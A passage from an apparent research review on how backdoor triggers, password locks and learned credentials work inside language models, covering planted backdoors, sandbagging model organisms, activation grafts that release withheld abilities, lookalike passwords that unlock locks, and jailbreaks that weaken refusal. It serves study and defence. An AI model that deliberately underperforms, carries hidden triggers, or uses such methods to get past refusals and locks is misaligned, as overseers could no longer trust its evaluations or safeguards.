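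Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found further signs of sharing by training backdoors away. They added six more backdoors to Gaperon after pre-training, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors made the model write in capitals or in lower case, describe something positive or negative, or output a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time by showing it the trigger followed by ordinary text.

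Removing either language trigger from the 8B model also removed the other. It affected the lower-case backdoor too, even though that one came from a later stage of training, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language triggers. Bouger and colleagues planted all eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B themselves, and further training on clean text left every one working, so ordinary forgetting was not the cause.

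All the triggers consisted of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. That can't be the full explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. The behavior a trigger causes also seems to matter. Bouger and colleagues found that a backdoor tended to disappear when the training changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing that backdoor directly did.

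### From a language switch to a credential

The early part of Gaperon's path is the part most likely to have a counterpart in a credentialed model. Attention heads have to combine information from several positions to check SudoLM's ten-token key, and a few early layers were enough for this in Gaperon. The work may again be spread over many heads, but this is less certain for a credential because the model learns it through fine-tuning on thousands of examples instead of pre-training on trillions of tokens. Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors from fine-tuning may have quite different circuits. Bouger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ablating about 3 per cent of the attention heads suppressed a backdoor. Password-locked models also come from fine-tuning, so they are a closer comparison than Gaperon in this respect.

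The bottleneck at the last position probably does not carry over to SudoLM in the same form. Gaperon's trigger comes at the end of the prompt, so the model recognises it at the same position where it chooses the next word. SudoLM's key comes before the question, so its tokens could combine at the end of the key, but the result would still have to travel forward to the last position. Patching only that position would show the signal arriving, but not where it had formed or whether it had already changed how the model represents the question.

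Switching to French and refusing differ even more at the output stage. In Gaperon, the last MLP contributes most of the shift towards French, whereas Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for Llama 3 8B from layer 12 of 32. If a key works by weakening that direction, its effect should appear well before the last layer. The Gaperon experiments also don't show how a network combines a trigger with a topic, as a credential requires.

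The reuse of language heads makes it more plausible that a credentialed model would reuse its existing refusal components, because a chat model can already refuse, just as Gaperon could already write French. The analogy is weaker for models that output a fixed string such as "Access Denied", because the fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently. The triggers also have opposite effects, since the Latin phrase switches French on and a valid key switches refusal off.

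The fake-trigger method would suit a credentialed model. A researcher could ask a restricted question once with the valid key and once with a random key of the same length, then copy activations from the first run into the second, one layer and position at a time. The earliest place where this turns the refusal into an answer would show where the model has recognised the key. For ordinary refusals, the researcher could patch from harmless requests into harmful ones to get a second list of heads, then count the overlap between the two lists, as was done for French.

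## How does a password lock withhold an ability and release it?

A password-locked model still has the ability it withholds. In most of the locked models that researchers have examined internally, some layers write a signal to withhold the answer, and a later layer reads that signal when determining the output. Overwriting the signal at a single layer, after it is written and before it is read, often restores the right answers. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) developed this account in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, using 48 models they had locked themselves. (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test.) In their password locks, as in SudoLM, the credential comes before the question.

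### Four kinds of lock

Tan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on four-choice school science questions. They locked each base model in four ways:

| Lock | What makes the model answer wrongly | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | An instruction to give wrong answers, with no training | 3 |
| Fine-tuned | The absence of a password | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning | A notice that an evaluation is in progress | 15 |
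| Rerouted | The absence of a password, with extra training that displaces the internal state | 15 |

Each trained lock comes in five versions per base model, made from different random seeds.

The fine-tuned models have to identify the right answer to produce the wrong one they were trained to give. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), a follow-up on some of the same models, explains that the training label without the password was always the letter after the correct one, with A following D. Accuracy without the password was between 0 and 4 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Ten of the 15 reinforcement-learning models learned a simpler strategy of giving the same letter for every question, which scored between 22 and 26 per cent. Unlike the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, neither kind imitates a weaker model.

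### The axis between locked and honest states

For each model, Tan and colleagues ran 40 questions in the locked condition and again in the honest condition, in which the model answers as well as it can. They then computed an axis *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> at each layer ℓ with the recipe that produces the refusal direction, subtracting the average locked activation at the last prompt token from the average honest one, *h̄*<sup>honest</sup>, and scaling the result to length 1. To test whether the axis matters, they ran the model in its locked condition and moved the activation along the axis to the average honest position:

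$$h_\ell \mapsto h_\ell + (t_\ell^\star - h_\ell \cdot v_\ell)\,v_\ell, \qquad t_\ell^\star = \bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} \cdot v_\ell$$

They call this edit a reference graft. It uses the same value *t*\* for every question, so it contains no information about any particular answer. If the graft restores the right answers, they must come from the model itself.

A graft's recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that it restores, a ratio of the same form as the percentage recovery used in activation patching. If a model scores 89 per cent with the password and 2 per cent without it, a graft that raises the locked score to 63 per cent has a recovery of 61/87, or about 70 per cent. Tan and colleagues count a run as recovered at that level or above.

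A graft differs from ablation, which sets the coordinate to zero. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that zero need not be neutral. In a fine-tuned lock on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate averaged −28 in the locked state and +68 in the honest one. As the researchers moved it from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low and then rose steeply about 61 per cent of the way along, near +31. Zero is only 29 per cent of the way, so ablation leaves this model on the locked side.

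The same problem appears in larger models. In a locked 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Le and colleagues recovered 94 per cent of the lost accuracy by setting the coordinate to its honest value at five layers, but only 6 per cent by setting it to zero. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, setting it to zero worked just as well. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that a direction, including a refusal direction, is irrelevant.

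Random disturbance mostly fails to release these locks. Le and colleagues recovered at most 1 per cent across their 11 fine-tuned models by grafting along random directions, and at most 3 per cent by adding noise to the weights. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) had more success with noise in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, raising accuracy in two password-locked models to 5.0 and 3.1 times the locked level. However, they reported the best score from many noise levels and several random draws, which can inflate the result by chance.

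### Write, then commit

At any layer, the residual stream splits into a part along the axis and everything else:

$$h_\ell = s_\ell v_\ell + h_\ell^\perp, \qquad s_\ell = h_\ell \cdot v_\ell$$

In Tan and colleagues' account, early layers detect the locked condition from the prompt and push the coordinate *s* towards its locked value. They call each push a write. At a later layer, in a step called the commit, the model reads *s* together with the rest of the state and puts an answer letter into *h*<sup>⊥</sup>. After that, *s* no longer affects the answer. They compare *s* to a sticky note in the margin of an exam sheet. Erasing the note helps only after the model has finished writing it and before it fills in the answer.

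This leads to the window rule. A single graft at layer ℓ should restore the ability exactly when

$$\ell_{\text{last write}} \le \ell \le \ell_{\text{first commit}}$$

If the graft comes too early, a later layer can write the locked value back, and if it comes too late, the wrong letter is already in *h*<sup>⊥</sup>, which the graft doesn't change. The window of layers where a graft can work includes both end points because the graft acts between layer ℓ and the next. The window is empty if the last write comes after the first commit, and restoring the ability may then take grafts at several layers.

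Tan and colleagues estimated the two ends separately. For the last write, they used the layer that writes most strongly to the axis. For the commit, they compared distances between prompts, ignoring the axis:

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\text{mean distance between prompts that end in the same letter}}{\text{mean distance between prompts that end in different letters}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the state contains no trace of the coming letter. The commit is placed at the layer where the ratio drops most.

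One Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned with a password lock scores 89 per cent with the password and 2 per cent without it. Its strongest write is at layer 15 of 32, and its estimated first commit is near layer 22. Tan and colleagues grafted one layer at a time and recovered at least 70 per cent of the lost accuracy at every layer from 11 to 19, but at no other layer they tried. Grafting at layer 13 recovered the most.

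The estimates predicted a window from layer 15 to layer 22, so the rule gets the order and rough location right but misses both edges by a few layers. Grafts at layers 11 to 14 worked even though the strongest write happens later, possibly because later layers read the coordinate before they write to it. An honest value at an early layer may then keep them from writing the locked one.

### Where single edits succeeded

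A single graft recovered the ability in 28 of the 33 models with prompted, fine-tuned or reinforcement-learning locks, and the median recovery across all 33 was 96 per cent. Tan and colleagues chose the layer using 20 questions that were not in the test set. When they reused the same axes and layers on another set of science questions, the graft recovered the ability in 25 of the 33 models, with a median recovery of 82 per cent.

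The layer with the strongest write also predicted the layer where a graft would work best (correlation 0.84), which in the median model was one layer later. The write measurements involved no grafting, so this result is predictive evidence for the first half of the account.

The second half has weaker support. In the published figures for each run, the best layer came after the estimated first commit in six of the 28 recovered models, by up to 12 layers. Three fine-tuned Mistral locks had estimated commits at layers 16 to 19, but their strongest writes and successful grafts were all between layers 27 and 30. A graft at layer 27 could not have changed the answer if the model had already committed to it by layer 19.

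Some of these misses probably come from how the ratio works. In a fine-tuned lock, the wrong letter is always the one after the right letter, so prompts that end in the same wrong letter also share the same right one. A drop in the ratio could therefore mark the layer where the model computes the correct answer, and the shift to the next letter could come much later. Choosing the wrong letter in each label at random would separate the two events.

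### The five failures

The single graft failed in five models:

| Model and lock | Strongest write | Estimated commit | Recovery, one layer | Recovery, all layers in the tested band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned (seed 1) | 12 | 16 | 0% | 16% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned (seed 3) | 10 | 19 | 2% | 47% |
| Mistral, reinforcement learning (seed 3) | 16 | 16 | 14% | 64% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned (seed 5) | 9 | 19 | −2% | 72% |
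| Qwen, reinforcement learning (seed 2) | 24 | 24 | 44% | 95% |

The Qwen reinforcement-learning lock fits the window rule well. It keeps writing through layer 26, but the first commit happens near layer 24, so no single layer comes after all the writes and before the first commit. Grafting many layers works because every commit then reads a value the lock hasn't corrupted.

In *Activation Flow*, Tan and colleagues found a single-layer edit that raised the first Mistral model's accuracy from 2 to 72 per cent, compared with 91 per cent when the password was present. This seems at odds with their suggestion that about 15 layers in this model each do a little writing and a little committing, which leaves no gap for an edit. They used 40 questions with known answers to search for one vector that, when added at one layer, made the correct letters rank highest. This vector was almost perpendicular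 to the honest-minus-locked axis. The same method also worked on a fine-tuned Qwen lock that the axis could not release at any layer.

So at least two of the failures came from the choice of direction, and one layer was enough. Directions other than the axis can also control a lock, just as directions other than the difference-in-means direction can control refusal. It is unclear whether the new direction reverses the signal for withholding the answer or leaves that signal alone and counteracts its effect on the letters.

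The random seed used in training also matters a good deal. The five fine-tuned Qwen locks differ only in their seeds, yet four responded to a single graft on the original axis and one did not respond at all. A finding about one trained lock may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

### Spreading a lock over the whole state

None of the 15 rerouted locks recovered from a single graft at any layer, and the median recovery was 2 per cent. Tan and colleagues made these locks by taking a fine-tuned lock and training it further on a second objective:

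$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(h_\ell, h_\ell^0))\big]}_{\text{password absent}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big[\lVert h_\ell - h_\ell^0 \rVert^2\big]}_{\text{password present}}$$

Here *h*<sup>0</sup> is the activation before this extra training, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term pushes the activations on locked prompts until they are perpendicular to their old values or point away from them. The second term keeps the activations on prompts with the password where they were. Both terms apply at every token position and every layer from 30 to 80 per cent of the model's depth.

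In an ordinary fine-tuned lock, much of the useful difference between locked and honest states can lie along one axis. The rerouted lock changes the whole state, so correcting one coordinate leaves the rest displaced, and the next layer displaces the state again. Le and colleagues tried to repair their own rerouted model by learning a map from whole locked states to honest ones. The error along the lock's axis fell to 0.01, but the model recovered at most 2 per cent of its lost accuracy.

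The rerouted model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original model's. Removing the weights added by the extra training restored the ordinary lock. Training can therefore determine whether a lock is localised or distributed without changing its behaviour much. An engineer would avoid this training objective if they wanted others to be able to inspect and remove the lock, but might choose it to resist tampering.

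Scoring only the answer letter can hide the difference between rerouted models and ordinary password locks. By that score, Le and colleagues' grafts seemed to recover 89 per cent of the lost accuracy in a rerouted model released by another team. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery with coherent text was only 35 per cent. In the same test, that team's ordinary password-locked models gave coherent answers.

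### A wrong password works as well as the right one

No graft on the axis released the rerouted locks, so Tan and colleagues turned to what attention reads from the password. At every layer, each token produces a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which contains the information they copy. The researchers stored the password tokens' keys and values and inserted them into locked runs whose prompts lacked the password.

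The password was "DEPLOYMENT-7731" between two vertical bars. With it, the procedure restored the full ability in all 30 fine-tuned and rerouted locks. The procedure is provably equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so this result was guaranteed. The informative results came from trying other strings.

| Source of the stored keys and values | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The true password | 100% |
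| "DEPLOYMENT-0000" between bars | About 100% |
| "GALVANIZE-9137" between bars | About 100% |
| "DEPLOYMENT-7731" without the bars | 60–70% |
| Only the first few tokens of the true password | Partial, rising with the number of tokens |

Removing the bars weakened the password more than replacing the word and all the digits did. The models seem to have learned to detect a code-like string between bars at the start of the prompt. By the same proof, a user who typed one of the wrong passwords would get the same result, so it comes from the locks themselves, not from inserting stored states.

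The training data explains fairly well why the model accepts lookalike passwords. Every question appeared once with the true password and once with nothing in front of it, so training never penalised the model for accepting a lookalike. IdentityLock has the same gap in its training data and accepted near-synonyms of its wake word. Greenblatt and colleagues included wrong passwords to avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues did not test an ordinary sentence in place of the password, so it is unknown how loose a match the model would accept.

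These results make a learned credential a poor means of authentication. A conventional password check requires an exact match, so changing one character makes it fail, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. The locked network also responds to strings that resemble the password. Someone who guesses the right format unlocks the ability without knowing the password, and someone who has part of the password unlocks part of the ability, which also indicates that the guess is close. Training on many decoys should narrow the set of strings that the model accepts, but no finite set of decoys can establish that only one string works.

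A safer design would leave verification to ordinary software, which could then add a marker for the model to read, much as trusted software adds the role line in Almheiri and colleagues' scheme. The marker would not need to be secret, but the software would have to remove anything resembling it from the user's text, because a model like these might treat an imitation as genuine.

### Which attention heads take part

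The window rule concerns whole layers and does not identify which components do the writing. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose coordination changes when a model underperforms. They used four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters and mainly studied underperformance caused by prompts. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together over 400 questions and linked the most strongly related quarter of pairs. They then grouped the heads into densely linked communities.

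When the prompt told the models to give wrong answers, attention heads had fewer links within their own communities. This happened in all four models with all four methods of finding communities. The average share of possible links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. In Mistral-24B, it fell from 7.0 to 5.9 per cent with one method. Rewording the honest prompt never changed the share by more than 0.24 points.

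Niyigaba and colleagues next ablated the heads that had lost the most links, at the last prompt token only. When Mistral-24B was told to underperform, this raised its accuracy on a general-knowledge exam from 24 to 53 per cent, while ablating random heads gave 22 per cent. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 27 to 65 per cent, and ablating random heads again made no difference. Ablating more of the selected heads also moved the residual stream further towards its honest state, along an axis built much like Tan and colleagues'. These heads may therefore help to write the signal, though Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim that the lost links cause the underperformance.

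The evidence is thinner for trained password locks. On two locked Mistral models, starting the reply with a promise of a correct answer gave 57.0 and 50.3 per cent accuracy. Also ablating the selected heads added half a percentage point in the first model and nothing in the second. Training a few new parameters on those heads gave about 52 per cent in both models. That beat a standard LoRA adapter, which reached 39 and 21 per cent, but in the first model it fell short of the opening promise alone. The selected heads are evidently a good place to train, but that doesn't establish that the lock acts there.

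In one rerouted Mistral model, ablating the heads whose activations had changed most gave 4 per cent accuracy, while ablating the heads that had lost the most links gave 37 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if rerouting changes so many activations that the size of a head's change is a poor indicator of its importance.

### From one wrong letter to a refusal

Tan and colleagues tested the window rule only on one-letter answers from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Grafting has worked on a wider range of models. Le and colleagues used it at five layers of each of 11 fine-tuned locks, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovered between 94 and 101 per cent. On locks that withheld programming ability, they recovered 92 per cent or more in three specialised coding models but only 39 per cent in a general one, which also lost fluency.

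In a longer answer, suppression may not happen at a single point. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform in free text, and the suppression was spread over many generated tokens. In three of four usable runs, no graft restored the ability without damaging the writing. Refusals are also free text, and in Sarvam-30B the change that accompanies refusal keeps developing as the model writes.

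The axis also depends on whether prompting or fine-tuning installed the lock. Le and colleagues found that the two axes were nearly perpendicular, and that grafting along the prompted axis recovered almost none of the ability that a fine-tuned lock withheld. Within one kind of lock, an axis computed from school science questions also released answers about hazardous biology, so the signal seems to mean "withhold the answer" whatever the subject. SudoLM's model could not rely on such a signal alone, because it has to keep answering ordinary questions without the key.

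These locked models all produce wrong answers or bad code rather than declining to answer. As one of their controls, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed two models never to answer the question. This lowered the share of links within communities by at most 0.18 points, less than the smallest drop when models were instructed to underperform. The result is slight evidence that refusing and deliberately failing involve different changes among the heads, but the prompt demanded this refusal, and training had not made it conditional on a key.

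## Does an unlocking trigger switch off refusal or change how the request is read?

An unlocking trigger makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Under a suppression hypothesis, the model still represents the request as harmful, but the trigger weakens the signal that would lead to refusal. Under a reinterpretation hypothesis, the trigger acts earlier and causes the model to represent the request as harmless, so no strong refusal signal forms.

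Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness mainly at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. The hypotheses can therefore be compared position by position:

| Measurement on a triggered harmful request | Suppression | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness at the request's last token | Stays high | Falls towards the harmless level |
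| Projection onto the refusal direction at the last prompt token | Falls | Falls |
| Whole activation at the last prompt token | Moves towards harmless prompts | Moves towards harmless prompts |
| Adding the refusal direction | Restores refusal | Restores refusal |
| Restoring harmfulness at the request's tokens | Changes little | Restores refusal |

Only the measurements that involve harmfulness separate the two.

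A trigger that follows the request cannot change anything at the request's own tokens, so it could change how the request is read only at later tokens. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), text placed after the request made Qwen2.5-1.5B comply with harmful requests, yet a monitor reading the model's harm representation flagged all of them and no harmless ones. A trigger placed before the request, like SudoLM's key, could work by switching off refusal or by changing how the request is read.

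### Backdoored models that answer harmful requests

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, favour reinterpretation. They planted three backdoors each in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that a phrase would make the model answer harmful requests. They then put the phrase before, inside or after 50 new requests and measured the attack success rate:

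| Model | Trigger | Before | Inside | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | "BadMagic" | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama 2 | "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | "BadMagic" | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 | "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's position has little effect. This is roughly true of two triggers in Llama 2, but "Discussing OpenAI" lost more than half its effect in both models when it came last. With 50 requests per test, gaps of ten points could easily be due to chance.

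In Llama 2, the trigger "Current year: 2024" worked on 64 per cent of requests when placed after the request, where it could not have altered the harm representation at the request's own tokens. This backdoor evidently doesn't need to change how the request is first represented, though it could still change how the request is represented at later tokens.

Li and colleagues also tried ten fragments of each trigger. In Llama 2, every fragment succeeded on at least 30 per cent of requests. "Magic" reached 36 per cent, and "cussing OpenAI" did slightly better than the full phrase. In Qwen2.5, "gic" reached only 6 per cent. These results suggest a loose match, like the one in password locks that accept lookalike passwords. However, Li and colleagues do not report how often the models answered harmful requests with no trigger, so some of Llama 2's 30 per cent could come from a general weakening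 of refusal.

Li and colleagues compared activations on harmless requests, harmful requests and triggered harmful requests at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31. At layer 1, activations for the two harmful groups were similar. By layers 11 and 21, activations for the triggered requests had moved towards those for the harmless group, and at layer 31 they were more similar to the harmless group than to the untriggered harmful group. Li and colleagues infer that the trigger makes the model process harmful requests as benign.

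Suppressing refusal could produce the same pattern. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, for harmfulness, refusal and everything else. An untriggered harmful request is at (1, 3, 3) and a harmless one is at (0, 0, 3). If the trigger removes only the refusal part, the triggered request is at (1, 0, 3). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the harmless request and 0.73 with the untriggered harmful one, even though its harmfulness hasn't changed. Li and colleagues do not state which token position they measured, and they did not include harmless requests with the trigger, which would show how far the trigger moves activations by itself.

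### What the pruning defence removes

The DeCNIP defence starts by searching for short strings that make a model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. Most of the strings it found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. In Llama 2, they succeeded on 80.34 per cent of requests on average, compared with 82.36 per cent for the original triggers. Similar searches can find such strings in models without a backdoor, so the strings DeCNIP found may not activate the planted mechanism.

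DeCNIP then looks for critical neurons, which are individual units in the MLP blocks. For each neuron, it averages the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests to get a baseline *A*<sub>normal</sub>, and compares this with the mean on triggered harmful requests, *A*<sub>trig</sub>. Among neurons with positive activations, it selects those for which

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda.$$

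In some parts of the block, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough margin. It then scales down the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1 per cent of the total.

Li and colleagues tested the defence on four backdoors in each of five models, using 712 harmful requests. It cut the mean attack success rate from 65.18 to 2.90 per cent, while the best of seven other defences cut it to 22.61 per cent. The paper's results for the individual attacks average slightly more than 2.90, at about 3.4 per cent. In Llama-2-70B, the defence cut the rate from 56.53 to 7.33 per cent.

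The selected neurons also contribute to other abilities, such as coding. In a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, scaling their weights to a tenth lowered the share of coding problems solved only slightly, from 48.9 to 47.9 per cent, but setting the weights to zero lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

The selection rule helps explain why, because it can select neurons that respond to harm along with neurons that recognise the trigger. For example, a neuron might average 2 on harmless requests and 6 on harmful ones, giving a baseline of 4. If it averages 5.5 on triggered requests, it passes the thresholds for Llama 2 (η = 1 and λ = 0.25), even though the trigger has slightly reduced its response to harmful requests. If the trigger instead lowers its average to 2, as one would expect if the trigger suppresses the neuron's refusal signal, the rule rejects it.

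After pruning, the representations of triggered requests moved away from those of harmless requests in the middle layers and closer to those of untriggered harmful requests in the last layers. Stopping the model from recognising the trigger would have this effect whether the trigger switches off refusal or changes how the request is read, so the defence's success doesn't favour either hypothesis.

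### Lower refusal projections, with and without a trained trigger

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained trigger lowered the projection onto the refusal direction in 95 of 100 paired cases, and the mean fell from 71.04 to 67.89. How much this fall matters depends on where harmless requests score on the same scale. The measurement also comes from the final layer of Llama 2 7B. Arditi and colleagues avoided such late layers because those layers may mainly reflect a refusal's opening words.

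Prompts can lower the refusal signal without any special training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction declined markedly on adversarial prompts. A lower refusal signal is therefore not specific to backdoors.

Nor does it identify the mechanism, because untrained prompts can lower refusal in different ways. *HARC* compared three types of successful jailbreak at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B:

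| Type of prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | Remains | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona prompts fit suppression of refusal, and the code prompts fit reinterpretation of the request. The reworded prompts fit neither, since the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. Signals of harmfulness reappeared during the reply for all three types, though more weakly for code. A model can therefore detect harm in its own answer after failing to detect it in the request.

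The choice of layer can hide these differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions separated in the late layers but were most similar around layer 12, the layer from which Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for Llama 3 8B. A drop in activation along a direction taken from around that layer could reflect less refusal, less perceived harm, or both.

Earlier evidence supports the idea that some prompts change how the model reads the request. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested, most strongly in Vicuna 13B. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most, distractors and poems, were not the most successful, so this reduction is probably only part of why jailbreaks work.

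Restoring the refusal signal also doesn't establish whether a trigger switches off refusal or changes how the model reads the request. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) studied an untrained attack that changes how software splits a prompt into tokens. Adding the refusal direction made the model refuse 78.7 per cent of the attacked prompts, while adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals. Restoring the signal is therefore sufficient for refusal, but the same kind of steering also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it would probably work even if the model had read the attacked prompts as harmless.

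A single direction can also miss part of the refusal signal. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested two models with a backdoor that changes the sentiment of their answers. On harmful requests the models had answered, adding the refusal direction raised refusals from 1.6 to 34.4 per cent in Gemma and from 0.8 to 38.3 per cent in Qwen. On requests they had refused, ablating three additional directions lowered refusals to 26.6 per cent in Gemma and 59.4 per cent in Qwen. A trigger that acted on those three directions could weaken refusal while leaving the projection onto the usual refusal direction high.

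### Measuring both signals on the same requests

To distinguish the hypotheses, a researcher needs to measure harmfulness and refusal on the same requests, with and without the trigger. Let *H* be the harmfulness score at the request's last token and *R* the refusal score at the last prompt token. The fall in each can be expressed as a share of the normal gap between harmful and harmless requests:

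$$F_H = \frac{H_{\text{harmful}} - H_{\text{triggered}}}{H_{\text{harmful}} - H_{\text{harmless}}}, \qquad F_R = \frac{R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{triggered}}}{R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}$$

*F<sub>H</sub>* and *F<sub>R</sub>* are the fractions of the harmfulness signal *H* and the refusal signal *R* that the trigger removes, measured relative to harmless requests. If the trigger suppresses refusal, *F<sub>H</sub>* should be near 0 and *F<sub>R</sub>* near 1. If it changes how the model reads the request, both should be near 1. For example, suppose *H* is 8 for harmful requests, 2 for harmless ones and 7.4 for triggered ones, while *R* is 10, 0 and 1. Then *F<sub>H</sub>* is (8 − 7.4)/(8 − 2) = 0.1 and *F<sub>R</sub>* is (10 − 1)/(10 − 0) = 0.9, so the trigger has removed most of the refusal signal but little of the harmfulness signal.

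Answering this question requires two scores that measure different things. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models, using prompts that some models refused and others answered. They computed a statistic that is zero if a score ranks prompts identically in every model and positive if it follows each model's own refusals. It was 0.04 for the score at the request's last token, 0.23 for the score at the last prompt token, and about 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. The score at the request's last token is therefore mostly independent of the decision to refuse.

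The harm score *H* is also sensitive to wording. Persuasive framing lowered it in all 15 models, and in every model a simple classifier using only word frequencies ranked reworded prompts better than the published harm score did. A fall in *H* might therefore reflect the trigger's wording rather than its trained effect. Replacing the trigger with a meaningless string of the same length in the untriggered runs would help control for this, as would adding the trigger to harmless requests. The last token of the request should also stay the same, because it strongly affected harm scores in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, so the trigger should not come at the end of the request.

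If both scores fall, the researcher still has to test whether the fall in harmfulness caused the fall in refusal, because a trigger could lower the two independently. One test is to reset only the harmfulness coordinate at the request's tokens to its untriggered value. If the model refuses again, the trigger needed the change in harmfulness to work; if it still complies, the trigger must be able to suppress refusal in another way. Copying in the whole activation from the untriggered run would be less informative, since it could also remove information about the trigger stored at those tokens.

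### The missing experiment on credentials

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied both readings to a credential-trained model. The harmfulness signal persisted after Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning, which is indirect evidence for suppression, but that training did not depend on a credential.

For SudoLM, the experiment would need to measure whether the model treats a question as restricted rather than harmful, since a question about tooth whitening is not harmful. A probe that mainly detects medical vocabulary would give the same score with or without the key, because the question is medical either way. The key would then appear to have only suppressed refusal, even if it had changed whether the model treats the question as restricted.

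*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) suggests a way to reduce this problem. It studied S1.1-7B, a reasoning model that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. To find a compliance direction, the paper gave the underlying Qwen model safety-related questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and varied the system prompt to make the model answer or refuse. It found a direction for perceived harmfulness the same way, using system prompts that made the model classify requests as safe or unsafe. Because the contrast comes from the system prompt, the directions depend less on the subject of the question.

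For a credentialed model, a researcher could similarly instruct the original model to classify the same medical questions as restricted or unrestricted, and use the difference in activations as a candidate direction. The direction would first have to pass a causal test in the trained model. Adding it to an ordinary question should cause a refusal without the key but not with it. If it passes, its score at the question's last token would show whether the key changes the model's classification of the question as restricted or only the refusal that follows.

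## Can a trigger's mechanism be removed without damaging ordinary refusal?

Researchers have removed many backdoors from open-weight models with little loss of general ability, but few checked whether the edited model still refused harmful requests. Where they did check, the damage ranged from almost none to a sizeable rise in harmful answers. The damage was often worse when the backdoor itself made the model refuse. This matters for credentials because a credentialed model refuses by design. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have removed the mechanism from such a model and tested whether ordinary refusal survived.

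### What to measure after a removal

An engineer might want to remove either of two mechanisms from a credentialed model. The first makes the model refuse restricted requests when the credential is missing, and the second lets a valid credential cancel that refusal. Removing the first should make the model answer restricted requests from anyone, while removing the second should make it refuse them from everyone, including users with a valid credential.

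Both removals call for the same measurements. The numbers below are invented, and show what removing the lock might do:

| Measurement | Before | After, if separable | After, if entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers restricted requests with the key | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Refuses restricted requests without the key | 97% | 4% | 6% |
| Refuses plainly harmful requests | 95% | 94% | 38% |
| Score on a general exam | 65 | 65 | 64 |

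The lock is gone in both cases, which differ only in the refusals of harmful requests. Removing the key's effect would instead push the first row towards zero. Entanglement might then cause the model to refuse ordinary questions, if it relies on the same components to keep refusal low elsewhere. The test should therefore include ordinary questions too.

The MMLU exam matters because a broken model can look like a repaired one. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) left out one step of their method for finding a backdoor's components, and the attack success rate fell to 0 per cent. But the model also solved none of its maths problems and scored 25.9 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

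A failed removal is weaker evidence than a successful one. A trigger's mechanism is separable from ordinary refusal if at least one edit removes it without damaging refusal, so a researcher whose edit damages refusal may have chosen a bad edit. But a successful edit can also mislead if the search for it was a kind of training.

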